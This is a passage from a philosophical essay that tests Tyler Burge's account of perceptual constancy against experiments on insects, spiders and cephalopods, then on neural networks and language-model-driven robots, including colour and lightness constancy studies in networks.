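| Other patch, test light | 40 | 60 | 80 |

A bee that had memorised the light from the trained patch would have gone to the other patch. The bees did not, so they were not matching the light itself. But the experiment does not rule out receptor adaptation. If the blue receptors double their sensitivity when blue light halves, a form of von Kries scaling, the trained patch produces its old signals again.

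In 2000, Michiyo Kinoshita and Kentaro Arikawa fed newly emerged swallowtail butterflies sugar solution on yellow or red paper under white light, then tested them under four colours of lighting. The butterflies still picked the trained colour from four colours and from a more complex collage, and could tell it from a similar colour. Brightness could complicate such tests, because this species prefers the brighter of two shades of the same hue, according to *Brightness Discrimination in the Crepuscular Moth Grapholita molesta*. Varying the papers' brightness independently of their hue would show whether it affected the choices. The butterflies also had time to adapt to each light.

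Beau Lotto and Martina Wicklein made adaptation a less likely explanation in 2005 by using several lights at once. They raised bumblebees with 64 artificial flowers on a black background, divided into four regions under different lights. The bees learned which flowers held food in every region, and still found them after the experimenters changed one region's light to one the bees had never seen. No single adjustment of the receptors could suit all four regions. A bee might still adapt again on entering each region, so a stronger test would change the light faster than the bee's receptors can adapt and record the bee's first choice.

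### Whether adaptation can be constancy

Receptor adaptation has uses unrelated to recognising surfaces. *Contrast normalization affects response time-course of visual interneurons* explains that light varies over several orders of magnitude, while a neuron has a limited range of responses. Adjusting to the average light and contrast lets the neuron use that range efficiently. Stable responses to a coloured flower could therefore be a by-product of keeping the receptors within their working range.

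Burge denies that such adaptation is in itself perceptual constancy. But in a note to *Perception: Where Mind Begins*, he cites a bumblebee study by Adrian Dyer as evidence of colour constancies "at the retinal level, with nearly no processing", and counts them as perception.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. Burge could reply that constancies are specific, and that separate adjustments in each type of receptor compensate specifically for the colour of the light. But then an eye with one type of adapting receptor merely tolerates changes in brightness, while an eye with three such types may perceive colour. That difference seems too small to separate registering from representing. The reply also doesn't explain why the retinal response should attribute a colour to a particular flower, as Burge thinks a percept must.

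### Contrast in the fruit fly

Adaptation cannot explain how fruit flies cope with sudden changes of light. When a fly passes from sun to shade, the light reaching part of its eye can change within a few hundred milliseconds, too fast for its photoreceptors to adapt fully. Ketkar, Gür and colleagues (2022), in *First-order visual interneurons distribute distinct contrast and luminance information*, measured how strongly ten flies, walking on an air-cushioned ball, turned to follow bright edges moving over a dark background. The edges had five different luminances but always the same contrast,

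contrast = (edge luminance − background luminance) / (edge luminance + background luminance)

The flies turned about equally at every luminance, though slightly more for the dimmest edges. But L1, a type of neuron that receives signals directly from the photoreceptors, responded more strongly as luminance increased, so something later in the pathway had to correct its responses. Ketkar and colleagues found that L1 and another type, L3, also carry a sustained luminance signal, which the fly's visual system uses to make this correction.

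Gür, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *Neural pathways and computations that achieve stable contrast processing*, traced the correction to two types of neuron one step further on. Responses at the output end of one type, Tm1, did not vary significantly with luminance at any of the five contrasts tested, from 20% to 100%. The circuit appears to divide the local signal by the luminance pooled from the surrounding region. In simulations of a natural scene, pooling over 8° kept the signals similar in sun and shade while preserving differences in contrast. Pooling over less than 1° flattened those differences.

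This stability does not amount to lightness constancy. Two surfaces with reflectances of 0.8 and 0.2 under the same light form an edge with a contrast of 0.6, however bright the light is. But a shadow that cuts the light on a uniform grey surface from 400 lux to 100 also forms an edge with a contrast of 0.6. The recordings don't show that the fly can tell a change of material from a change of lighting. An experimenter could test this by training flies to respond to only one kind of edge, with contrast matched and other cues, such as blur, available.

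Burge would probably class the fly's correction as sensory registration, as he seems to class the fly's correction for its own turning. Dividing by a local average looks like the general weighting and averaging that Burge finds in non-perceptual senses. But Wallach's rule for human lightness uses the same kind of ratio, so the difference between registration and perception must lie in how the rest of the visual system uses the ratio.

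### Size and distance

In 1988, Miriam Lehrer and colleagues trained honeybees to find food on artificial flowers at a particular height. They kept changing the flowers' sizes, so the bees could not judge a flower's distance from its visual angle. The bees apparently used how fast each flower's image moved as they flew over it. Adrian Horridge and colleagues reported in 1992 that bees could also learn a disc's real size when its distance varied.

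These results look like size constancy, but image motion offers a short cut. For a bee flying past a disc of size S at distance D and speed v,

visual angle ≈ S / D
image speed ≈ v / D
visual angle / image speed ≈ S / v

When a bee flies past a stationary disc at a steady speed, the ratio of the disc's visual angle to the speed of its image doesn't depend on distance. If the bee flies at 50 cm per second, a disc 4 cm wide has a visual angle of about 11.4° at 20 cm and 5.7° at 40 cm. Its image moves at about 143° and 72° per second, so the ratio is 0.08 seconds at both distances. The bee could therefore identify the disc by this ratio without estimating its distance. If the disc moved in the same direction at half the bee's speed, the ratio would double, and a bee that relied on it alone would treat the disc as 8 cm wide. A bee that still recognised the disc would have to be using other information.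 Human size constancy also relies on proximal cues, so using this ratio wouldn't by itself rule out constancy. Constancy would be more likely if bees succeeded with several independent cues.

Jumping spiders provide a clearer case of error. Their main eyes have receptors in layers, and *Jumping spider uses fuzzy eyesight to judge distance* (2012) reports that the two deepest layers both contain a green-sensitive pigment, although green light focuses only on the deepest. The layer above always receives a blurred image, and the amount of blur depends on the object's distance. In *Depth Perception from Image Defocus in a Jumping Spider*, Nagata and colleagues (2012) changed the colour of the light to test whether the spiders use this blur to judge distance.

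Nolte, Hennes and colleagues (2017), in *A Note on the Depth-from-Defocus Mechanism of Jumping Spiders*, explain the reasoning. A lens focuses red light further back than green, so an object in red light can produce the same blur as a nearer object in green light. For a simple thin lens with focal lengths f_red and f_green, an object in red light at distance D has the blur of a green-lit object at distance D′, where

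1/D′ = 1/D + (1/f_green − 1/f_red)

If the term in brackets were 0.1 per centimetre, prey 3 cm away in red light would appear 2.3 cm away. Real spiders using only one main eye jumped accurately in green light but fell short in red. National Geographic's *Jumping spiders use blurry vision to judge distance* reports that a model of the eye's optics correctly predicted how far they would miss.

Natural light contains more green than red, so the spider's visual system works as if the light were green. This assumption resembles a formation principle. Blur also provides enough information to estimate distance. When Nolte and colleagues applied a standard computer-vision method to simulated images from a spider's eye, with objects 0.9 to 3.1 cm away, the median error was as low as 7.2%. They say the spider's own mechanism is unknown.

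A critic could say that the blur sets the force of the jump directly, without any estimate of distance. Testing whether red light also changes how the spider responds to the size of its prey would help to decide. In the example, a spider that combined visual angle with estimated distance should judge the prey to be about 23% smaller than it is. If the same error affected both its jump and its choice of prey, a single misjudgement of distance would explain both better than two separate reactions to blur.

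In 2016, Vivek Nityananda and colleagues looked for size constancy in praying mantises. They fixed a coloured filter over each eye, like the lenses of old 3D glasses, which let them vary the apparent distance and visual angle of simulated prey independently. The mantises struck most often when binocular disparity placed the prey 2.5 cm away. If the mantises also preferred prey of one physical size, the visual angle that drew the most strikes should have halved when the apparent distance doubled. The researchers found no such pattern and concluded that mantises do not use stereo vision to judge size.

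In 2018, Nityananda and colleagues found that mantis stereo vision also works differently from human stereo vision. Mantises could judge distance by matching places where the image was changing, even when the dot patterns shown to the two eyes did not match. This is an efficient way to find moving prey, but it does not combine disparity with visual angle to recover size. The mantis could lack size constancy but have what Burge calls distance constancy, a notion that Ganson and colleagues reject.

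Cuttlefish also use binocular disparity. In 2020, Rachael Feord and colleagues fitted them with coloured glasses and showed them images of shrimp. When the disparity made the shrimp appear in front of the screen, the cuttlefish moved to a suitable distance from its apparent position and struck at empty water. Squid can use blur to judge distance, according to *Stereopsis in animals*. Neither ability shows that a cephalopod perceives real size. Changing visual angle and apparent distance independently, as in the mantis experiment, would test that.

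### Bees in flight and ants on their way home

Burge's verdict on bees depends on what they are doing. Schwarz quotes *Origins of Objectivity* as saying that bees "do not rely on perceptual capacities when they are flying fast in route". Experiments in tunnels show why he might think so. Bees keep to the middle of a tunnel by matching the speeds of the images on their two sides. If the left wall is nearer, its image moves faster, and the bee moves right until the speeds match. When experimenters move one wall in the direction of flight, its image slows down and the bees drift towards it. The comparison of image speeds can explain this drift without assuming that the bees misjudged the distance to the wall.

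Burge credits bees with colour constancy and denies only that they use perception in fast route flight. Schwarz reads him too broadly, as denying content to bees' visual states in general, when he complains that Burge overrules biologists. But Schwarz also asks why we cannot explain what a bee does by what it notices and wants. In route flight, it seems natural to explain the bee's behaviour by saying that it noticed an approaching wall. Burge has to show that this explanation adds nothing to one based on the comparison of image speeds.

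He treats path integration by desert ants in a similar way. Cheng's *How to navigate without maps* describes it as running continuously in the background while the ant travels. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues showed that desert ants measure distance by their strides. After ants had walked 10 m from their nest to a feeder, the researchers altered the legs of some of them. On the return journey, ants with normal legs walked about 10.2 m before searching for the nest, ants on stilts about 15.3 m, and ants with shortened legs about 5.8 m.

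Burge can explain why the ants on stilts walked too far without saying that they misjudged the distance. They took roughly as many strides home as they had taken out, he can say, and the strides were now longer. This is an example of what he calls "computation without representation". Ganson and colleagues point out that his discussion of arthropod navigation relies on a distinction between merely transforming the input and adding to input that doesn't determine the answer. A stride count only has to be stored and compared. Coliva reports that Burge says the same about navigation by landmarks and by map-like systems, which he thinks can guide an animal without representing spatial relations.

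Bees that measure distance by image motion can also make large mistakes. In 2000, Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues had bees fly about 6 m through a narrow patterned tunnel to find food. The walls were so close that their images moved very fast, and as a result the bees returned to the hive and performed dances that normally indicate food well over 100 m away. Burge can say that the dance correlates with the amount of image motion, and that bees following the dance fly until they have experienced a similar amount. That explains where they would search without assuming that any bee represents metres.

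A 2001 experiment with desert ants is harder for him. Sandra Wohlgemuth and colleagues trained ants to walk over a series of steep hills and then tested them on level ground. The ants walked roughly the horizontal distance between nest and feeder, not the longer distance they had covered on the slopes. On a slope at angle α,

horizontal distance = distance walked × cos α

so 10 m of walking on 45° slopes covers only 7.1 m. The ants must somehow have allowed for the slope, since stride counts alone would have taken them too far.

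This correction is as specific as Burge expects a constancy to be. It compensates for slope, much as shape constancy compensates for slant, and keeps the measured distance stable when the number of strides changes. Burge could reply that it is only another transformation of bodily signals, but he makes an exception for path integration that draws on perception. If the ant's sense of slope has a constancy, as he thinks proprioception can, then on his account the ant's path integration may represent distance.

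### A boundary or a gradient

Burge's threshold does not divide invertebrates neatly into species that represent and those that do not. There is good evidence that honeybees have colour constancy, but in fast flight they may steer by simple comparisons of image speed. Praying mantises judge distance with two eyes but apparently don't use that distance to judge size. These differences fit Burge's preference for applying the test to particular capacities. Even if the boundary were sharp for each capacity, animals would still have different mixtures of perceptual and non-perceptual senses.

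The capacities also seem to form a gradient. Each type of receptor can adapt separately, a circuit can divide one signal by the average of its neighbours, and an animal can combine several cues to the same property. Each of these increases the range of conditions under which a response follows something in the environment. The experiments do not show a point along this gradient at which explaining the response starts to require the idea of accuracy. Burge can still draw a sharp line, but he has to justify it by comparing explanations, because an animal's success at recognising a colour or size does not show which explanation is right.

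Flexible behaviour would not provide a sharper line. *Invertebrate Minds* describes an Australian digger wasp that builds a tower over her nest in stages, each guided by her perception of what she has already built. She cannot make a minor repair, or adjust when an experimenter buries the tower in sand and makes it useless. The essay suggests that this may be perception without thought. Burge could agree if the wasp recognises the tower's shape from different positions, however rigidly she uses what she sees.

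## The difference between invariance and constancy in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, change during training. Engineers often want a network's output to stay the same when an image changes in ways that don't matter for the task, and they call this invariance. It is easy to confuse with perceptual constancy because both involve a stable response to varying input. But a network's response, like an insect's response to a flower in changing light, can stay the same for several reasons, and not all of them amount to constancy.

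### How networks learn invariance

Many vision networks begin with convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A simple filter subtracts each pixel's value from the next pixel's value. For the row 2, 2, 8, 8, the results are 0, 6, 0, and the 6 marks an edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 2, 2, 2, 8 and the results become 0, 0, 6. Pooling then summarises neighbouring results, often by keeping only the largest. The largest is 6 in both cases, so the output no longer depends on exactly where the edge was.

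Training can add other kinds of invariance. In data augmentation, engineers alter copies of each training image, for example by cropping or brightening them, and train the network to give the same answer for every copy. Contrastive training, which needs no labels, adjusts the weights so that two altered copies of one image produce similar outputs and copies of different images produce dissimilar ones.

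A network f is invariant to a set of changes if, for every image x and every change g in the set,

f(g·x) = f(x)

The edge detector is invariant to small shifts but not to brightness, since doubling every pixel value doubles its output to 12.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that convolution and pooling, repeated over many layers, convert images into formats that tolerate more and more "nuisance variation", such as changes of position or pose. This would show how a mind could get from particular experiences to a general category such as *triangle*, a step that Locke and Hume left obscure. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), Buckner argues that the successes of deep learning make it more plausible that rational thought can develop without innate theories or concepts. His moderate empiricism allows for some innate structure. Convolution itself builds in the assumption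 that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears. Burge's theory is compatible with this kind of empiricism, because it doesn't require a perceptual system to start with innate concepts. But it also raises the question of whether the resulting states are accurate or inaccurate about anything.

### What constancy requires

An image depends both on the distal property of interest, s, and on everything else that affects it, n, which engineers call the nuisance:

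x = r(s, n)

Here r is the process that forms the image. For lightness, s is reflectance and n includes the illumination. For size, s is an object's size and n includes its distance. A network with ideal constancy would meet two conditions:

f(r(s, n)) = f(r(s, n′))
f(r(s, n)) ≠ f(r(s′, n)) whenever s and s′ differ

Constancy requires a network's output to stay the same when only the nuisance changes, and to change when the distal property does. Invariance requires only the first. For example, a network that gave the output 7 for every image would be invariant to everything but would not have constancy.

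The 2023 survey *Advancing Perception in Artificial Intelligence through Principles of Cognitive Science* mentions attempts to achieve size constancy by making networks scale-invariant. A scale-invariant network can give an adult the same label at 10 m and at 20 m, despite the change in image size, but it would also treat a 9 cm doll like a 9 m statue of the same shape. Size constancy requires different outputs for the doll and the statue. Similarly, contrastive training on copies with altered colours teaches a network to disregard colour, which is nearly the opposite of colour constancy.

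Data augmentation changes the image, whereas a nuisance variable such as lighting is part of the scene. Brightening a photograph multiplies every pixel value by the same factor. Moving a lamp brightens some surfaces, darkens others and shifts the shadows, by amounts that depend on the shapes in the scene. A network can be invariant to brightening the photograph and still fail when the lamp moves.

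No network can meet both conditions for every possible scene, because of the underdetermination problem. If the only input is visual angle, for example, an adult at 20 m and a child at 10 m get the same output. If distance also had no effect on the output, the adult and the child would get the same output at every distance. The same reasoning applies to objects of every other size, so a network perfectly invariant to distance could not distinguish sizes at all. A real constancy can hold only approximately, and only in the kinds of scene for which the system's assumptions are roughly true.

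A system can also achieve constancy while keeping information about nuisance variables such as viewpoint. Burge and Burge point out that information about viewpoint persists in the higher areas of the visual cortex and in percepts. Someone reaching for a tilted plate needs to perceive its slant as well as its shape. A network could likewise estimate shape and slant separately. Its internal state as a whole would then change with every change of viewpoint, while its estimate of shape stayed the same.

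### Dividing by the scene mean

A simple network for judging surfaces might divide each luminance by the mean luminance of the scene. Suppose two scenes each have three patches of equal area. The reflectances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the first scene and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 in the second. The table shows the patch with a reflectance of 0.5, with luminances in cd/m².

| Reflectances in the scene | Illumination | Luminance of the 0.5 patch | Mean luminance | Output |
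|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 100 lux | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1,000 lux | 159 | 159 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 100 lux | 15.9 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 1,000 lux | 159 | 74 | 2.1 |

The illumination cancels out, so the output is invariant to it. But the same grey patch produces an output of 1.0 in one scene and 2.1 in the other, which is higher than the 1.8 for the near-white patch in the first scene. The output tracks how a patch compares with its surroundings rather than its reflectance.

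We could also describe the network as estimating reflectance on the assumption that every scene has an average reflectance of 0.5. Multiplying its outputs by 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.5 in the first scene, which is correct, and about 1.07 in the second, which would mean that the patch reflects more light than it receives. On this description, the network has a constancy that fails badly in dark scenes. Humans make similar errors, as when charcoal-coloured paper alone in a spotlight looks white.

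The arithmetic is the same on both descriptions, so it cannot determine which is right. Invariance is a property of a mapping, so anyone who knows the mapping can check it, but constancy also depends on which scenes the system normally deals with. If every scene had an average reflectance between 0.45 and 0.55, the network's estimates would always be within about 11% of the truth, and its output would track reflectance quite well.

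This fits Burge's anti-individualism. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he explains it as the view that most representational states are the kinds of states they are partly because of their relations to a wider environment. For a network, the nearest thing to a normal environment is usually its training data. According to the 2023 survey, constancy in AI largely depends on what those data contain. This dependence is a limitation for an engineer, but an animal's formation principles also suit the environment in which they developed. It is less clear whether a collection of photographs is an environment in the relevant sense.

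### Five tests for a network

Burge's account suggests five tests that a network should pass before we say that it perceives:

1. Its output tracks a distal property across large changes in the image.
2. Assumptions about the world explain its errors.
3. It attributes the property to a particular thing.
4. The standard by which it is accurate or inaccurate is its own, and not only its users'.
5. An individual that acts makes use of what it produces.

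Researchers can measure distal tracking by varying s and n separately. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses 253 experiments on colour, size and shape. Burge and Burge warn against mistaking neural activity that correlates well with a property for perceptual representation of that property, and the warning applies to artificial units too. A layer may carry information about slant that affects nothing the network does later. A better test than correlation is to change the activity that carries the information and see whether the output changes accordingly.

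The pattern of errors can show what a network relies on. Suppose a network learned to estimate distance from photographs all taken 1.5 m above the ground. If it uses an object's angle below the horizontal, as frogs apparently do, then raising the camera to 3 m should make it estimate 10 m for an object on the ground 20 m away. An assumption about the camera's height predicts both the direction and the size of this error. If the estimates instead went wrong whenever the file format changed, no assumption about the scene would explain the errors.

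Many networks fail the test of attribution to particulars. Burge gives a percept the form "this F", which requires an element that refers to an individual thing. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, takes an image as a whole and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. A high probability for "panda" does not refer to a particular panda, and a second panda in the image gets no separate output. Networks that draw a box around each object come closer, especially if they follow the same object from one video frame to the next, though a box may only mark a region of the image.

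Some philosophers would demand more than this. Edmund Husserl objected to empiricist theories of abstraction. He argued that things are similar only in some respect, so grouping them by similarity requires already grasping that respect. If he was right, a network that pools similar patterns would still need something like logical devices for identity and quantity before it could represent objects. Burge's test is easier for a network to pass because he denies that perception needs such devices. This denial is one of his main criticisms of Quine.

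### Whether training can supply a function

Teleosemantics may not need natural selection, which played no part in shaping AlexNet's weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the training targets. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also uses function to explain how AI systems can have content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on Shea's theory to argue that functions can come from learning and design if the internal states reliably guide successful behaviour.

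*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) shows how easily a classifier meets Dretske's conditions, which tie representation to learning. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet correlates with images of pandas, and training links that pattern to the output "panda" partly because of this correlation. But this leaves a distality problem much like the toad's. AlexNet encountered only images and labels, so the pattern could have the function of indicating pandas, images of pandas, or images that people label "panda". If the labellers had mistaken a certain kind of bear for a panda, a network that repeated their mistake would meet its training objective perfectly.

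The choice of objective therefore matters. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports a related argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that a language model's function must involve the world and not just the training material. In vision, contrastive training requires only that copies of an image produce similar outputs, whereas a network trained to match reflectances measured with an instrument has a target in the scene itself. If it estimates a reflectance of 0.9 for a surface whose reflectance is 0.5, the squared error, a common measure of loss, is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and training reduces the loss by making such estimates more accurate.

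Burge would object that a function is not enough. In the interview, he says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". But his argument that accuracy and biological success can diverge has less force here, because for the reflectance network a lower loss is greater accuracy on the training scenes. The harder problem is that engineers chose this standard. Adams and Maher use the philosopher John Haugeland's distinction between original and derivative intentionality, or aboutness. A secret signal has derivative intentionality because it is about something only if two people have agreed on what it means. The network's output may count as an estimate of reflectance in the same derivative way. Adams and Maher would also require the network to be able to correct itself, which it cannot do once its weights are fixed.

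That argument is stronger for a network's outputs than for its inner states. Suppose the reflectance network develops activity that varies with the slant of surfaces, because slant affects how much light they receive. This activity exists because it reduces errors about reflectance, so it has a function that nobody assigned to it. People chose the goal it serves, but no engineer decided that it should stand for slant.

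Burge's theory does not explain how objectification starts in a system. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that his account begins with sensory systems that already have the right causal and functional connections to the environment. Animals had already acquired these connections by feeding and moving about, whereas an image classifier has only images that people collected.

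### Robots and the agency condition

Butlin denies that AlexNet is an agent, although it meets Dretske's conditions for agency as well. His reason is that its outputs have no effect on its later inputs. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system receives rewards instead of correct answers, and what it does affects what it encounters next. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and corrects it by

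error = reward + γ × value of best next action − value of this action

where γ discounts later rewards. If an action earns nothing immediately but leads to a situation worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 and a current estimate of 4, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. The estimate rises, and the system becomes more likely to take the action for the sake of what follows. Butlin counts such systems as agents because they learn to do things as means to later success. A system that learned to play Atari games in this way qualifies, even though it acts only in a game.

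Butlin sets aside Burge's account of agency, with its examples of eating, mating and navigating, as too closely tied to biology. Robots run by multimodal models, which take images as well as text, fit those examples better than a game-playing program does. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave such models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but none put any laundry into the washing machine.

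These models also do well outside that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of any system designed for robots, although most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

The robot acts in the ordinary sense that it walks, lifts and turns its head, and its movements change what the camera receives. It is less obvious which individual is acting. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, treats robots as tools that a general AI agent can operate, and notes the delays between the agent's commands. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. If the controller guides each movement and the model only chooses what to do next, neither alone corresponds to Burge's whole animal. The best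 candidate for the individual is the robot together with the model and controller that run it. A frog also has separate circuits for choosing prey and moving its legs, and we credit its actions to the whole frog. But unlike a frog's brain, which belongs to one body for life, one model can run many robots and do unrelated work.

The robot's goals come from its instructions, and it has no needs like an animal's need for food. This matters because, for Burge, an animal's activities help determine what its percepts are about. A robot that has to put boxes on shelves at least deals with boxes and shelves rather than pixel patterns, so its tasks could play part of the same role. I would count the agency condition as partly met. The main doubt is whether there is a lasting individual with goals of its own.

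Even if the robot is an agent, its vision may not be perceptual, since Burge also regards very simple organisms as agents. Success in a newly lit room is some evidence of constancy, but Artificial Analysis changed the lighting, layout and props together. If the robot fails with the laundry, the cause may be its grip. A simulator would allow a sharper test because the experimenter sets every s and n directly. The experimenter could move only the lamp, or replace a box with a larger one further away that projects the same outline, and see whether the robot reaches the right distance and opens its hand to the right width.

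## Measurements of constancy in vision networks and vision-language models

The most direct measurements of constancy in networks use scenes made with computer graphics, where researchers know and control the reflectance of every surface. In these scenes, networks can equal or exceed people's constancy for colour and lightness, though they often rely on different cues. Researchers test vision-language models by asking them questions about images, and the results are harder to interpret.

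### Colour

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to name the surface colour of an object floating in a rendered room. They combined 1,600 chips from the Munsell system, a standard catalogue of surface colours, with 279 natural lights and more than 2,000 object shapes. The networks received simulated L, M and S cone signals and had to pick the right chip. The lighting often shifted these signals by more than the difference between neighbouring chips, so a network that ignored the lighting would usually pick the wrong chip.

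The researchers then tested their simplest network, DeepCC, under four new lights. It picked exactly the right chip about 80% of the time. They also scored each answer with an index that, unlike the Brunswik ratio, counts errors in every direction,

constancy index = 1 − (error in chosen colour / colour shift caused by the light)

If the light shifts a surface's colour by 10 units and the network picks a chip 2 units from the correct one, the index is 0.8. DeepCC scored above 0.83 in three-quarters of cases, near the top of the range for people. A control network of the same design, trained under a single light, named 86% of the chips correctly under that light but almost none under the new lights.

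Flachot and colleagues tested the networks in the room used for training, with the same six coloured patches on the back wall. When they removed the patches, DeepCC's accuracy fell to 40% and its median index to 0.62. Giving the patches the wrong colours lowered the index to 0.22. When they pasted an object lit by a tinted light into a neutrally lit room, the index fell below zero, and DeepCC did no better than the control network. DeepCC was using the surroundings to allow for the light, as human vision does, so people could not be expected to pass that last test either. Four other networks hardly relied on the patches, but they also failed when the whole background was wrong. Networks with similar scores can therefore depend on different parts of a scene.

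DeepCC's constancy also depended on the colour of the light. Its average index was 0.86 under yellowish light, which resembles some natural daylight, but 0.64 under reddish light unlike any in its training. People are less likely to notice light changing between blue and yellow than between red and green, perhaps because their vision compensates better for blue–yellow changes. Flachot and colleagues suggest that the variation in natural daylight explains both results.

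Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, compared people and a network on the same task. The network, introduced by Heidari-Gorji and Gegenfurtner in 2023, estimates the surface colour at every pixel. For the comparison, the researchers retrained its later layers on ordinary views of two virtual scenes, an office and a landscape. People wearing virtual-reality headsets memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, then tried to pick it out from five lizards under one of five lights. One of the five lizards had the same reflectance as the original, and another sent the eye the same light as the original had under neutral light.

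The researchers then made one cue at a time uninformative. They placed the lizards on a leaf whose colour in the image stayed the same under any lighting, added a bright object that always looked white, or shifted the scene's average colour to offset the colour of the light. The table shows how much the constancy index changed in each case, in percentage points.

| Cue made uninformative | People, office | Network, office | People, landscape | Network, landscape |
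|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local surround | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Brightest region | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.3 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −21.0 | −37.1 | −10.7 | −64.0 |
| Scene average, by changing surfaces | −74.5 | −87.1 | −67.2 | −78.4 |

People and the network both lost most of their constancy when the researchers changed the surfaces throughout the scene. Added objects disrupted the network much more than they disrupted people, though Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that the network's score in this condition is unstable. Across all conditions, the network's results correlated with people's at 0.55, a higher correlation than any of six other algorithms achieved. In the office, however, its correlation was 0.79, barely higher than the 0.77 of an algorithm that just estimates the light from colour differences at edges.

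The difference between people and the network was clearer in a second experiment. Fixing the leaf's colour reduced people's constancy only when the light had a contrasting colour, such as yellow light with a purple leaf. The network's constancy fell about as much when the light's colour was similar to the leaf's as when it contrasted. In the office it fell by 3.1 points under similar light and 3.9 under contrasting light, and in the landscape by 24.6 and 27.6. According to the paper's discussion, the network showed the same pattern as people, but these figures do not support that.

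### Lightness

Murray, Brainard and colleagues reported in *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception* (2023) that a network trained to estimate reflectance had partial lightness constancy, as people do. The network failed at matching shades in images unlike its training set.

In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) followed this with a direct comparison of people and a new network. Both matched grey patches on two cubes in a rendered room. One cube stood in the shadow of a large sphere, and a lamp of varying strength lit the other. On Thouless's logarithmic version of the constancy index, people averaged 0.32 and the network 0.79.

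If a patch in shadow has a reflectance of 0.40 and the lit patch receives four times as much light, the average human score corresponds to matching the shadowed patch with a lit patch of reflectance about 0.16, and the network's score to a match of about 0.30. The comparison favours the network, because it had trained on over 100,000 similar images, whereas people were viewing matt, simply lit objects on a flat screen and do much better in richer scenes.

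The researchers then removed cues. When they adjusted one cube so that the surroundings of both patches had the same luminance, people's average score fell to 0.09, but the network's did not fall significantly. When they removed the shadows from the floor, the network's constancy dropped sharply, while people's hardly changed. Several people said afterwards that they had not noticed shadows were sometimes missing.

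The network's mistakes followed from its reliance on shadows. Without them, it estimated nearly equal light on the two cubes and attributed the lit patch's extra luminance to a higher reflectance. It behaved as if lighting were even unless there were shadows, so we can predict which patch it will get wrong and in which direction. Burge does not require a perceiver to use human cues, and bees presumably don't use all of them. The network's different use of cues therefore makes it a worse model of human vision but isn't evidence that it lacks a constancy.

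### Illusions shared by networks and people

A network that separates reflectance from lighting using the same assumptions as people should also make some of the same errors. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained small networks to estimate reflectance in artificial scenes of overlapping surfaces, like fallen leaves, under uneven light. The training included no illusions, but the networks' errors resembled simultaneous contrast. Some networks, all of them trained on three-dimensional scenes, also reproduced White's illusion, in which a grey bar looks lighter when it interrupts a black stripe than when it interrupts a white one, even if most of its border is with white.

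Later results have complicated this explanation. Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2025), in *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy*, trained a larger network on rendered images of solid objects. The network reproduced most of the illusions they tested, including simultaneous contrast, and followed people's lightness matches more closely than three classical models did. But it did not reproduce White's illusion or one based on a checkerboard, so training on three-dimensional scenes is not enough to produce White's illusion.

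It is also unclear whether a network must estimate reflectance to share human illusions. York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision* reports that the illusions disappeared when Patel's team instead trained the same system to clean up blurry or distorted images, which suggests that the illusions come from trying to estimate reflectance. But *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) reports human-like illusions in networks trained to remove noise or blur. Saha and colleagues' networks, which learned only to rebuild images from edges, also shared human illusions.

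The studies used different networks and images, which may explain why their results conflict. In any case, a shared illusion is weak evidence of constancy by itself. A network that exaggerates contrast at edges will reproduce simultaneous contrast whether or not its output tracks reflectance when the lighting changes. Illusions are more informative in a network that has already passed a test of constancy, because they help to show how it achieves constancy.

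### The problem of distal labels

Flachot, Patel and colleagues trained their network mainly to reduce the squared error between its reflectance estimate at each pixel and the true value from the rendering program. This error can be small across varied lighting only if the estimates follow reflectance and not luminance, so the researchers were training the network to have constancy in scenes like those in the training set. People never receive the correct reflectances, as Flachot and colleagues acknowledge, so the network's success does not show how constancy could develop without them.

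However, training on labels produced constancy in the colour experiment only when the lighting varied. The control network learned from the same chip labels as DeepCC, but under one light, and it had almost no constancy.

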